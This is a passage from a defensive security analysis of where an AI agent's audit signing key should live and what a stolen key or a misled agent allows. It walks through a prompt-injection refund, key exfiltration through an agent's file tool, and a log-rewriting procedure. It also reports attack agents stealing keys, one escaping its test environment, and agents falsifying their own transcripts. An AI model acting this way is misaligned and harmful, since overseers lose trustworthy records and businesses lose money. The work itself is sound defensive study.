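Azure Key Vault is a Microsoft service for storing keys and passwords, so the agent had used one operational key to reach a store of others. If the shop keeps its audit signing key in a vault that the agent's login can read, a thief who steals that login can take the signing key as well.

Reconciliation can also detect a theft too late to stop it. If the shop compares lists once a day, it may learn of a five-minute theft almost a day later. Comparing every hour shortens the delay but still leaves the thief time to act, so the shop also needs narrow permissions and spending limits on the key.

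The behavior of these agents can reveal a theft sooner. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and that its bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the same of such tools in general, but warns that later ones may be harder to notice. A stolen key also gives the thief a valid login, so alarms for failed logins won't go off. Even conspicuous requests will be missed if nobody is monitoring them. When a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from its test environment and broke into a sales application at the software company WorkOS, the company later acknowledged that it had been slow to notice the requests.

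### What key thieves look for

Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that from 3 October to 5 November 2026, the company's network of decoy computers captured requests from agents in another ARTEX operation, including the agents' working memory. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the largest campaign in those records stole model provider keys from AI applications exposed to the internet. The agents tested each key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which paid for the AI models that ran the next searches. The records listed hundreds of targets, though Amazon says the attackers did not necessarily breach all of them.

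In one credential theft campaign, the operators told the agents to grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. An audit signing key would probably get a low grade, because it doesn't log in to anything. It is mainly useful to a thief who wants to alter the log, such as an employee hiding a mistake or the other side in a lawsuit.

A thief who wants only money may still pick up the audit signing key by accident if it is stored with the others. Suppose a developer at the shop uploads the file with all five keys to a public GitHub project and deletes it a minute later. Git, which tracks changes to the code, keeps the earlier version. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked keys, gave an ARTEX agent a simulated project with nine planted credentials. Help Net Security reports that the agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, including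 one that a developer had supposedly removed in the next change. More than 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

### The audit signing key alone

A thief with only the audit signing key, *sk*, can sign any statement about the agent, and the auditor's program will accept the signature. The thief can't issue a refund, read an order or send an email as the shop. For refunds, the payment company expects the payment key and won't accept a signature made with *sk* in its place.

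The simplest use of a stolen audit signing key is to invent an event. The thief might write a record in which the agent refunds 90,000 cents for an espresso machine, or one that frames the agent for something worse, such as emailing the customer list to a competitor. If several agents share one signing key, the thief can choose which of them to name in the `actor` field.

The thief can also rewrite history. With the key, the employee who tried to change the kettle refund from 4000 cents to 400 can finish the job:

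1. Change the amount in line 2 and sign the new line.
2. Compute the digest of the new line 2, put it in the `prev_hash` field of line 3, and sign line 3.
3. Repeat step 2 for every later line, up to the end of the log.

If a signature takes 50 microseconds, a plausible figure for Ed25519 on an ordinary computer, a thief with the audit signing key can re-sign a full day of 432,000 records in about 22 seconds. The re-signed log passes every signature and chain check.

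To do any of this, the thief needs more than the key. They also have to get the forgery in front of a verifier, for example by gaining write access to the place where the shop stores its log. The signer's next genuine record can still expose the forgery. If the signer keeps the digest of the latest line in its own memory, that record will contain the digest of the original last line. That line is no longer in the rewritten log, so the chain breaks there. The thief avoids this break if the signer takes the digest from the stored file, or if the thief rewrites only a log that the signer no longer adds to.

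The other way is to leave the shop's log alone and give an altered copy to somebody who has no other copy, such as an insurer or a journalist. The insurer checks it with the shop's real public key and finds nothing wrong. If the shop then produces the original, the insurer has two logs that both verify. It can conclude that somebody misused the key, but it can't tell from the signatures or the chains which log is genuine.

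Reconciliation also helps here, this time by checking each record against the payment company's refunds. An invented refund has a record but no matching refund. The altered kettle refund still has a match, so the counts agree, but the amounts differ by 3600 cents. The shop should therefore compare amounts as well as references.

The check works only for actions that an outside service also records. Farley's format, for example, includes records of calls that the shop denied or held for human approval. A denied call never reaches the payment company, and the company may have no record of an approval made inside the shop. Someone with the stolen key could add a manager's approval to a disputed refund, and the payment company's list would still match the false record. This is probably the most damaging use of the key, since the log may be the only evidence of who approved what.

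Theft of the signing key is also hard to notice. A thief who uses the payment key leaves entries in the payment company's list, but a thief with the signing key can sign false records on a private computer without leaving a trace. The shop may learn of the theft only when a forged record turns up or when it finds signs of an intruder on the signer's machine.

### Why honest records become doubtful

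A valid signature is evidence only because nobody except the signer could have made it. Once a thief has the signing key *sk*, a valid signature no longer shows which of them signed the record, even if the thief never forges one.

Theft of the signing key also casts doubt on records from before the theft. Suppose the shop knows that somebody copied the key at noon on 1 December. The shop cannot trust a record just because it is dated before noon, since the thief can put any time in `ts_ms`. A record dated 10:00 could be the genuine kettle refund or something the thief wrote that evening. To tell them apart, the shop needs evidence from outside the log that the record existed before noon. The section "Protecting earlier records after the signing key is stolen" explains how to produce such evidence.

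This doubt can also help the shop when it is in the wrong. If a genuine record shows that the shop's agent charged a customer twice, the shop can point to the theft and call the record a forgery. The customer then has to prove the double charge some other way, such as with a bank statement.

### DigiCert's exposed log key

In May 2020, DigiCert, a company that issues website certificates, learned that an intruder might have taken the signing key of one of its public logs. It then had to decide what to do with old signatures.

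The log, called CT2, was part of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates. Owners of web addresses can watch the logs for certificates issued without their permission. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed certificate timestamp, a signed promise to list the certificate. Google's Chrome browser required each certificate to have timestamps from more than one log.

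According to DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020), the key that signed CT2's timestamps "may have been exposed" through critical flaws in Salt, a program that manages many servers from a central one. Rowley (2020), writing for DigiCert in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, explained that the flaws let an attacker connect to the central server without logging in and send it jobs. An attacker could have used such a job to retrieve CT2's signing key. When DigiCert set up the log, Salt required the central server to be reachable from the public internet.

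Rowley didn't think the intruder had taken the key, because they were openly running other services on the machines and didn't seem to realize they had access to it. But DigiCert couldn't rule out theft, so it assumed the key had been taken. Whoever held the key could have signed a timestamp for a certificate that CT2 never listed. They could not have issued the certificate itself, because DigiCert ran its certificate business on separate systems with separate keys.

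DigiCert stopped adding certificates to the log on 3 May, and the log was retired on 19 May. DigiCert's three other logs ran on different infrastructure and kept operating normally.

DigiCert treated signatures from before and after 5 p.m. on 2 May differently. CT2 regularly signed a tree head, which is a digest of the log's whole contents. The last tree head that Rowley trusted was from 5 p.m., two hours before his first estimate of the break-in. Certificates covered by that tree head were in the log before the intruder arrived. Later timestamps had no such evidence, and DigiCert told certificate issuers to replace them with timestamps from another log. DigiCert said certificates with earlier timestamps would keep working because Chrome's rules already required them to be in several logs.

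Chrome was more lenient about the date. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, announced that CT2 timestamps inside existing certificates would still count if they were dated before 4 May, UTC. This cut-off was roughly a day after the suspected theft, and one reader asked why Chrome would accept signatures made in between. O'Brien replied that an earlier cut-off would not have protected anyone, because every affected certificate also had a timestamp from another log in good standing, and Chrome was now relying on that one. Rejecting CT2 entirely would have made millions of certificates fail.

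The old signatures remained useful because of evidence that didn't depend on the stolen key, especially the second log. The shop has only one signer. For refunds, the payment company's list can partly replace a second log, but no similar record exists for the agent's internal decisions.

### Both keys

A thief with both keys can issue a refund and then forge a log record to account for it. In the earlier comparison, two of the 412 refunds had no explanation. Suppose the thief who made them also has the audit signing key and can write to the log. They insert two records that attribute the refunds to the agent, and re-sign every line that follows. The log now has 407 successful refunds instead of 405, and the five remaining differences all have innocent explanations, so an auditor who relies on the comparison would conclude that nothing is wrong.

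If the thief can't write to the log, they can't add entries to explain the two refunds, so the comparison still finds them. The thief can only show a false log to someone who doesn't have the real one.

Even a thief with both keys and write access can't remove the refunds from the payment company's list, so the shop can check each refund against other records. For a genuine refund, the model provider should have a request from the agent just before it, and the support system should have a customer's message about the order. The payment company may also have the network address that the refund came from. A careful thief with the model provider's key could fake the model request too, but each extra detail gives them another chance to make a mistake.

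When both keys are in the same process, a thief usually gets them at once. Suppose a thief has a 1 in 20 chance of getting a shop's payment key in a given year, and a 1 in 50 chance of getting its audit signing key. If the thefts are independent, the shop has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing both keys that year. If both keys are in one file, the chance is at least 1 in 20. In practice, the chance of losing both separate keys is somewhere in between, because an intruder who gets into one of the shop's machines will look for a way into the others.

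### No stolen key, but a misled agent

Prompt injection doesn't require any key. Suppose a customer bought an espresso machine for 90,000 cents five months ago as order 1207, and the shop gives refunds only within 30 days. The customer sends a message with a paragraph claiming to be from the shop's returns department and approving a full refund for the order. The model mistakes the paragraph for a real instruction and returns `issue_refund` with that order and amount. The agent program attaches the payment key, the payment company pays the refund, and the signer records what happened.

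Every check correctly passes, because the agent did issue the refund at that time and for that amount. The refund is one of the 405 that match the payment company's list. Key separation does not prevent the refund, because both keys worked as the shop had set them up.

Afterwards, the record shows that the refund came from the agent and not from a thief with a copied key, so the shop knows to look at the conversation instead of cancelling the payment key. The shop can also search the log for other refunds with the same pattern. The record holds only the tool call, so the shop needs the stored conversation to find out why the agent made it. If the record also contains a digest of the customer's message, the shop can show that nobody has edited the message since the record was made.

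The shop has to check its log against its own rules to notice the refund. It could list every refund on an order more than 30 days old and have an employee read the related conversations. A tool gateway could apply the same rule before the payment and refuse the call.

Hostile text can also lead to the theft of a key. The attacker at METR got the model provider's key by asking an agent for it. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* describes a less direct route in Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent on GitHub projects. The agent read comments and other text that strangers could write. The action removed secrets from the environment of the commands the agent ran, but the agent's file-reading tool lacked this protection. It could open `/proc/self/environ`, the file where Linux lists a program's own environment variables, which here included the key for Anthropic's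 models.

The shop's original design kept all five keys in environment variables. If its agent had a similar file-reading tool, one hostile message could have exposed the payment key and the audit signing key together. With the signing key in a separate signer, the same message could expose only the four operational keys. The attacker could still spend the shop's money, but refunds made with the copied key would not appear in the log, so the shop could find them by comparing the lists.

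### The four cases side by side

The table assumes that the signer is separate from the agent and that the shop compares its log with the payment company's list.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do | What the log still proves | How the shop can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment key only | Issue refunds within the key's permissions, but not forge records | What the agent did, for every action the signer recorded | Refunds with no matching record; unusual spending or network addresses |
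| Audit signing key only | Invent records, frame an agent or re-sign an edited log, given write access or a verifier to deceive; not issue refunds | Nothing by its signatures alone; outside evidence can still confirm individual records | Records with no matching refund, or with a different amount; two conflicting logs; signs of a break-in at the signer |
| Both keys | Issue refunds and, with write access to the log, add records that explain them | Nothing by its signatures alone, and a match with the payment company's list no longer shows that the agent made the refund | Refunds with no customer message or model request behind them; unusual network addresses |
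| No key, but a way to mislead the agent | Get the agent to take any action that its tools and keys allow | That the agent took the action, but not that the shop would have wanted it | Refunds that break the shop's rules; customer complaints; a review of the conversations |

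## Why the agent should not be able to sign its own record

Only an attacker with both kinds of key can act and then rewrite the log to match. The argument for keeping the signing key away from the agent has three premises:

1. The agent process is more exposed than a small signer, because it reads untrusted text and runs tools.
2. Whoever controls a process can use every key within its reach.
3. A record is weak evidence about a party that could have made it up.

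If these points hold, the agent's process should not have access to the audit signing key. Exposure and control are concerns about break-ins, but weak evidence would be a problem even if nobody ever attacked the shop, because an outsider reading the log couldn't know that no attack had happened.

### How exposed the agent process is

Ordinary programs treat text from strangers as data, but the shop's agent puts a customer's message into the same model context as the shop's own instructions, and the model can't reliably tell which to obey. Pirch and colleagues tested four widely used agents that run on the user's own computer and accept add-ons, and all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. One of them, OpenClaw, had more than 100 published vulnerabilities, five of them critical, within about six months of its release in November 2025.

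Agents also expose secrets when nobody is attacking them. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case found by the security company NordLayer. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a configuration file that held the access token it needed, along with production passwords and a token for the personnel system. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. When a copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant printed all of the computer's environment variables instead. The shop's file of five keys, including the audit signing key, would have leaked in the same way.

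Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs most commands. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, when a user chose not to be asked again, Claude Code saved the approved command to a settings file, sometimes word for word, with any password typed into it. Developers then uploaded some of these files with their projects. The security company Apiiro searched 104,185 public copies of these files and found 1,379 distinct secrets in 1,122 of them. Two popular scanning programs both missed 215 of those 1,122 files, because a password inside a command often has no recognizable format. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked.

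GitGuardian counted everything uploaded since January 2025, including what was no longer public. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials, 5,343 of which worked when detected.

Add-ons also leak credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages that extend what an agent can do, and found that 520 of them, about 3%, had security issues that leak credentials. Anyone could have used 89.6% of the leaked credentials immediately. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings that looked like API keys in the posts and comments of 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though these weren't necessarily working keys.

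Some of the evidence points the other way. GitGuardian's monthly count of leaks fell 92%, from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian says it doesn't know why. It had also found that code changes written with Claude Code in 2025 leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate, but Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026) attributes this to the speed of AI-assisted work rather than to a particular assistant. Most of these figures describe coding agents on developers' machines, and a customer-service agent with three tools has fewer ways to leak a key.

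None of these studies also counts break-ins at small signers, so that side of the comparison rests on the signer's design. A signer accepts one kind of request in a fixed format, adds a digest and returns a signature. It needs no language model, browser, shell or add-ons. A field of the record may contain a customer's words, but the signer copies them without acting on them.

A simple signing program can still run on a badly exposed machine. The software that managed DigiCert's servers put the company's log key at risk without any agent involved. The shop has to consider everything that can reach the signer's machine, including whatever installs its updates.

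### What control of a process gives an attacker

An attacker who can run code inside the agent process can read its memory, its environment variables and any file the process can open. Encrypting the audit signing key on disk doesn't help, because the process must decrypt the key to sign. A security chip that never releases the key prevents the attacker from copying it, but they can still use it by requesting signatures from the chip as long as they have access to the process.

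Prompt injection usually gives an attacker less control than this, because the attacker can influence what the model requests but is limited to what the agent's tools can do. If the shop's agent can only read orders, issue refunds and send emails, no customer message can make those tools print an environment variable. An agent with a shell tool is more exposed, because a shell can do nearly everything the process can. The premise therefore holds in full when an attacker can run code, but only within the limits of the tools when the attacker can just mislead the model.

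A rule inside the agent program, such as one that makes the file tool refuse to open the key file, is a weak safeguard for the signing key because it runs inside the process it is supposed to restrain. Text that subverts the agent can also subvert the rule. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists this kind of safeguard among four recurring causes of credential theft from agents and developers. Pirch and colleagues found the same weakness in all four of their agents, which enforced file permissions and processed input at the same privilege level.

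*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) checks today's agents for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 have a full equivalent, and 65 are missing, most of them protections. By default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent. Audit is one of the gaps. An agent writes its own audit trail, whereas an operating system keeps the trail where the audited program can't change it.

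A process can access data outside its own memory. In a 2025 attack that Ganesan describes, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting the AI tools on those machines to search for them. The attack worked because any program running there could read the keys on disk. Moving an audit signing key to a second process under the same user account would not have protected it.

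### Records written by the party they describe

Auditors outside computing already give less weight to what a party writes about itself. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard for audits of US public companies, states that evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence only from internal sources. This is a practical concern for agents too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a July 2026 evaluation had falsified parts of their own transcripts, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and always on a small scale.

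Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof of what such a record can't show. Its model is generous to the audited party, which may leave actions out of its log but never invents them. Suppose the shop claims that a manager approved every refund made after the 30-day limit, and the agent's log lists two such refunds, *a* and *b*, both approved. Two histories fit this log:

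```
History 1:  the agent made a and b                            claim true
History 2:  the agent made a, b and c; nobody approved c,
            and the agent left c out of the log               claim false
```

The log is the same in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. Calling the claim true would be wrong in the second history, and calling it false would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because a record that was never written has no signature to check.

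Although a party's own record can't prove its claim, the record can still be evidence against that party. If the shop's log lists a late refund that is missing from a complete list of approvals kept by someone else, the claim is false.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose an agent program that falsified its own log. They added a hash chain to a coding agent's log, then made the program omit the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. A second log, kept outside the agent program, recorded what passed between the program and the model, and comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsehoods. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks, the software on which developers build agents, and found that the agent program was the only writer of the record in every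 one.

A record can be false without bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that the researchers ran as released, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply, requested a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, these or similar rejections left gaps in 19. Among 365 unaltered records, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

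Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. In one experiment, researchers changed each of 115 records in one place and gave the altered and original copies to AI models and to people. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals as altered. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Three people read each copy, and by majority vote they caught 37% of the altered ones.

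The experiment supports requiring more than a separate key. If the agent program reports "refund of 4000 cents" and the signer signs whatever it receives, the signature proves only that the signer received the report, and the record's accuracy still depends on the agent. The signer needs to observe the action independently, for instance by sitting on the path that the refund request takes. The next section compares ways to do this.

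The "party" in the premise can also be the whole shop, not just the agent. If the shop runs the signer, the log is independent of the agent, so a manager at the shop can rely on it to check what the agent did. A customer in a dispute with the shop can't rely on it in the same way, because the shop controls both the signer and the agent.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One was separation of privilege, the idea that a mechanism needing two keys is more robust than one needing a single key. Different programs, organizations or people can hold the two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to unlock the mechanism. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command.

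The shop's two keys fit the principle only partly. A safe-deposit box opens only when both keys are used, but the payment key alone is enough to pay a refund. A thief would need the signing key only to make the log match the refund. Separating the keys therefore makes a theft harder to hide, but no harder to commit. For the principle to cover the payment itself, a second party would have to approve each refund before the payment company accepted it.

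Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that protection mechanisms should be as simple as possible also supports a small signer. Their reason was that a mistake that opens an unwanted way in doesn't show up in normal use, so people have to find it by inspecting the program line by line. People can do that for a small component but not for a language model. In the study by Dai and colleagues, the outside log and its checks took about 230 lines of standard parts, not counting the rules for reading each log format.

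Saltzer and Schroeder were much less hopeful about using records of compromise to protect computers. Some people had suggested that a system that reliably records break-ins might not need more elaborate ways to prevent them. For example, a thief can get at the papers in a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, but the owner will find the cabinet damaged. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a computer break-in usually causes no physical damage, and that a clever attacker can erase any other traces, including records of tampering stored inside the system.

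An audit log signed by the agent process is such a record, so Saltzer and Schroeder's objection applies to it in full. A separate signer removes part of the objection, since the attacker can no longer undo the evidence from inside the agent. Somebody still has to look at the evidence, and there has to be something useful they can do once they discover the theft. Saltzer and Schroeder's example was a military plan, which its owners can replace if they know the enemy has seen it. The shop can try to recover a stolen refund, but it can't make its customers' stolen addresses secret again.

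### What separation does to the odds

A hypothetical example illustrates how much the separation between the two keys matters. The agent process has a 10% chance of being compromised in a given year, and attackers who compromise it have a 5% chance of then taking over the signer. Anyone who gets the signing key can also write to the stored log.

If the agent process holds both keys, one break-in is enough, and the chance that somebody acts as the agent and rewrites the log is 10%. With a separate signer, the attacker has to succeed twice:

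```
0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%
```

The risk falls from 1 year in 10 to 1 year in 200. Nearly all of that improvement depends on the 5%. If a single administrator account controls both machines, and attackers in the agent process have an even chance of reaching that account, the 5% becomes 50%:

```
0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 5%
```

The two machines are as separate as before, but the benefit has mostly gone.

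A separate signer is also one more thing to attack. Give it a 1% chance of falling in a year when the agent is safe, perhaps through a flaw in its own software. The chance of losing at least one key then rises slightly:

```
0.10 + (0.90 × 0.01) = 0.109, or 10.9%
```

The shop is slightly more likely to have some security incident, but much less likely to have the worst kind. The chance of losing the audit signing key by either route is 0.5% + 0.9% = 1.4%, compared with 10% when the agent holds the key.

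| Arrangement | Acting and rewriting the log | Losing the signing key at all | Losing at least one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent process holds both keys | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Separate signer | 0.5% | 1.4% | 10.9% |
| Separate signer, one administrator account | 5% | 5.9% | 10.9% |

On these figures, a separate signer makes the signing key safer unless an attacker in the agent process has more than a 91% chance of reaching the key. At that point, the 0.9% risk from attacks on the signer alone cancels out the risk that separation removes.

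The calculation covers only the loss of the signing key, not the false requests that an attacker in the agent process could send to the signer.

### Service providers already keep logs

For some actions, the shop doesn't need a signed log, because the payment company and the model provider keep their own records, which the agent can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs. Every copy matched their outside log byte for byte and led to the same findings. If a provider keeps a complete list of the actions that matter, and the operational key can't edit it, a signed log of the same actions adds little proof that they happened.

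Ganesan points out, though, that a service can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person whose credentials it uses. Zhao constructs an example in which a firm's mail gateway shows four outgoing emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log has a valid signature but lists only three. The gateway's log can't establish whether the agent sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the agent's log dropped the entry, or an employee used the same account.

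A log kept by someone other than the agent can also be lost. In the same example, the firm loses one hour of a server's approval records while moving its storage. Nobody can then tell whether a person approved an email sent in that hour. Zhao argues that the auditor should report the loss as a record-keeping failure and leave the question of approval undecided.

A provider also sees only what reaches it. Dai and colleagues built a case in which software changed a failing test's output to a passing one before it reached either the model or the agent's log. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false result, as the provider's copy would have. A separate log of the processes run on the machine showed that the test had failed, and it revealed the change in all 11 runs in which there was a failing result to change. The provider's copy would also lack any of the shop's internal decisions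 that never reached the provider.

### Append-only storage

Many storage services can be set to let users add records but not change or delete them. If the agent writes its log to such a store, an intruder can't change the record of yesterday's kettle refund, and the shop has no signing key to protect.

This may well be enough for a company that only wants to check its own agent. Just as a separate signer keeps the signing key out of the agent's reach, this setup has to keep the permission to delete records out of its reach. If the agent's storage login can turn off the protection, the setup fails for the same reason as one that keeps a signing key in the agent's environment variables.

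*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the protection of agent logs on a four-step scale: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Signing lets third parties verify records without relying on the system that produced them, which matters once a record leaves the store. For example, the shop might send its insurer a file with last month's refunds. The insurer can verify signed records with only the shop's public key. If only the storage service protects the records, the insurer needs access to that service or has to trust that the shop copied the file honestly.

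Append-only storage also does little to establish who wrote a record. Anything with the agent's storage login, including an intruder, can add a false record, and the store will preserve it like any other. A signature from a signer that observed the action narrows down where the record came from.

An intruder who stole the signing key could add false records to the store but could not replace the genuine ones already there.

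### An administrator who can reach both keys

Companies usually rent computers from a cloud provider, and a few administrators can start, stop and reconfigure everything in the account. Such an administrator may be able to give themselves permission to use the audit signing key, or replace the signer's program. Putting the keys in separate processes does very little to stop that person, or a thief with their login.

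This objection is correct, and the 5% result above quantifies the risk. Even then, the risk is half what it would be with both keys in the agent process, because some intruders never reach the administrator account. None of the leaks described earlier in this section required administrator access. They happened because the agent, its settings or its add-ons could reach the secrets.

Ganesan's design, which nobody has fully built, does not promise to stop attackers who have administrator rights on a developer's machine, but it aims to make their interference visible. The component that holds the keys regularly signs a short message to show that it is running, so an attacker who stops it leaves a gap in the messages that others can prove. This fails if the attacker can also get signatures from the key, because they could then fill the gap.

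Dai and colleagues concede a similar limit. If an operator rewrites the outside log, it no longer proves anything, and the only remaining evidence is a copy that the operator doesn't hold, such as the model provider's. Saltzer and Schroeder's suggestion that different organizations look after the two keys applies here. The shop could put the signer in a second cloud account with different administrators, or pay an outside company to run it. Either would lower the 50%, but the shop would have another account or supplier to manage. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whom the shop has to convince. Its own managers may be content to trust the administrator, but a regulator investigating the shop has less reason to.

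### False confidence

A log full of valid signatures looks like proof, so people may trust it more than they should. The shop might then be worse off than with a plain text file that everyone knows is unreliable. Saltzer and Schroeder had a related worry that focusing on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may produce false confidence in the whole system.

The false logs that passed their hash chain in all 28 runs show how this could happen. Dai and colleagues also found that AI models overrate the evidence in agent logs. They asked three models to answer questions about each run, quote the passages they relied on, and mark which passages rested on something other than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share of their quotations that had such support by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. The study did not compare signed and unsigned logs, so it doesn't show that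 a signature makes the error worse, but a signature seems unlikely to make readers more skeptical.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across several organizations, recommends signed records. It says that a signature records the signer's commitment to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the action happened. This commitment is still useful in a dispute, since a company that has signed "refund of 4000 cents" can't easily claim later that the refund was 400.

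Giving up signatures would not make readers less overconfident, because they overrate ordinary logs too. It would help more if the auditor's program reported each check separately. A report of only "log valid" could lead readers to assume that everything in the log is true and nothing is missing. A better report for 1 December would list the results: 432,000 signatures valid, chain unbroken, 405 refunds matched to the payment company's list, and managers' approvals not compared with any record from outside the shop.

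## Where the signing key is held and who may use it

Keeping the audit signing key in a separate signer prevents an attacker in the agent process from copying it. But the attacker can still get false records signed if the signer signs whatever the agent sends. The operator therefore has to decide both where to keep the key and which programs may request signatures.

### Holding a key and having signing access

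Signing access is the ability to obtain signatures from a key without being able to read or copy it. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, gives its users this access. So does a cloud key service, which keeps private keys and signs data for approved callers. SBO3L's *Signing model*, the documentation of a system that signs records of agents' decisions, recommends a key service for real use. The SBO3L program sends the service a digest and receives a signature, while the private key stays in the service.

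A key service cannot determine from a digest whether the record behind it is true. Suppose the shop puts its audit signing key in a key service and gives the agent process a login that lets it request signatures. An attacker who controls that process can write a record of a 90,000-cent refund that never happened, send its digest to the service, and get back a valid signature.

Signing access is still less useful to an attacker than a copy of the key. The access ends when the shop cancels the login, whereas a thief with a copy can keep signing on a private computer. Signing through the service is also slower. If each request takes 10 milliseconds and the attacker sends one at a time, re-signing a day's 432,000 records takes 72 minutes, compared with about 22 seconds using a copy.

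The service can also count its signatures. If it made 432,001 on 1 December and the log holds 432,000 records, the shop has one signature to explain. (It may be innocent, because a program that doesn't get a reply will often ask again.)

An attacker with even ten minutes of access can still sign records with any date in them and save them for later. Those records will continue to verify after the shop has cancelled the login.

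### Five places to keep the key

**In the agent's process.** *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls before they run and keeps a signed log of them. Its Python library, AgentGuard, runs inside the agent program, and the program's settings include the path to the private signing key and an optional password for it. An attacker who can run code in the agent can therefore read both the key and the password. The short examples from Agent Receipts (2026), an open-source project for signing records of agents' actions, also keep the key in the agent process, so the project warns developers not to use them in production.

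The signing key can be held by a separate process, the signer, which runs under a different user account from the agent. An operating system normally stops one user account from reading another's memory and private files. To copy the key, an attacker in the agent process would need administrator rights on the machine or a flaw in the signer. Pipelock, a program that inspects agents' traffic and signs records of it, works this way. *Mediator Receipts*, by Pipelock's developer, Waldrep, warns that running the program under the agent's own account undoes the separation. Pipelock can't enforce the use of separate accounts, so whoever installs it has to set them up.

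Agent Receipts recommends a similar arrangement, in which a background program holds the key and receives events from the agent over a local connection. An attacker who compromises the agent can't copy the key but can send false events. The project also offers a proxy that records tool calls as they pass through it, so the record doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

When a key service holds the signing key, an attacker needs a login that is allowed to request signatures, or an administrator account that can grant itself that permission. The shop gains most if only the signer has such a login. The signer can then refuse badly formed records before requesting a signature, which the service can't do when it receives only a digest.

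**In attested secure hardware.** Some processors can run a program in memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. They can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that includes a digest of the program. The shop can require an attestation with the expected digest before a program receives the audit signing key. An administrator who replaces the signer with a different program then gets no key, which partly answers the earlier objection. An attacker would need a flaw in the signer's program or in the hardware.

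Attestation shows which program is running, but not that its inputs are true. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) points out that an attested program can still take an unauthorized series of actions. Likewise, an attested signer will sign a false report from a trusted program.

**With an outside custodian.** Another organization can hold the key and sign the records. An attacker or a dishonest manager at the shop would have to break into that organization to get the key. Waldrep considers this the strongest evidence and the hardest to deploy, and Pipelock doesn't offer it yet. The custodian can vouch only for what it observes. If the shop just sends it records, its signature shows that the shop made these statements, not that they are true.

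| Where the key is | What an attacker must control to copy it | What an attacker must control to get a false record signed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent process | The agent process | The agent process |
| Separate process, another user account | The signer, or an administrator account on its machine | Any program whose records the signer accepts |
| Key service | The service provider's own systems | Any login that may request signatures, or an account that can grant this permission |
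| Attested hardware | A flaw in the isolated program or in the hardware | Any program whose records the signer accepts |
| Outside custodian | The custodian's systems | Any program whose records the custodian accepts, unless the custodian observes the actions itself |

Storing the key in a more secure location makes it harder to copy but does little to stop false records. An agent that can submit records about itself can get false ones signed in any of the five arrangements, unless a custodian observes the agent's actions directly.

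### CloudTrail, a log that AWS signs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is such a custodian for actions on its own cloud. Its CloudTrail service records requests to AWS services in a customer's account. AWS runs those services, so it can record the requests without relying on the customer's software to report them.

AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that CloudTrail computes a digest of every log file it delivers to the customer's storage. Once an hour, it also delivers a digest file that lists that hour's log files and their digests. AWS signs the digest file with a private key that the customer never holds, and uses a different key pair in each geographical region. The customer can fetch the public key and check the files.

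Each digest file also contains the signature of the previous one, so a validation tool can detect a missing file. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, CloudTrail delivers a signed digest file even for an hour with no activity. An hour with no activity therefore looks different from one whose records somebody deleted.

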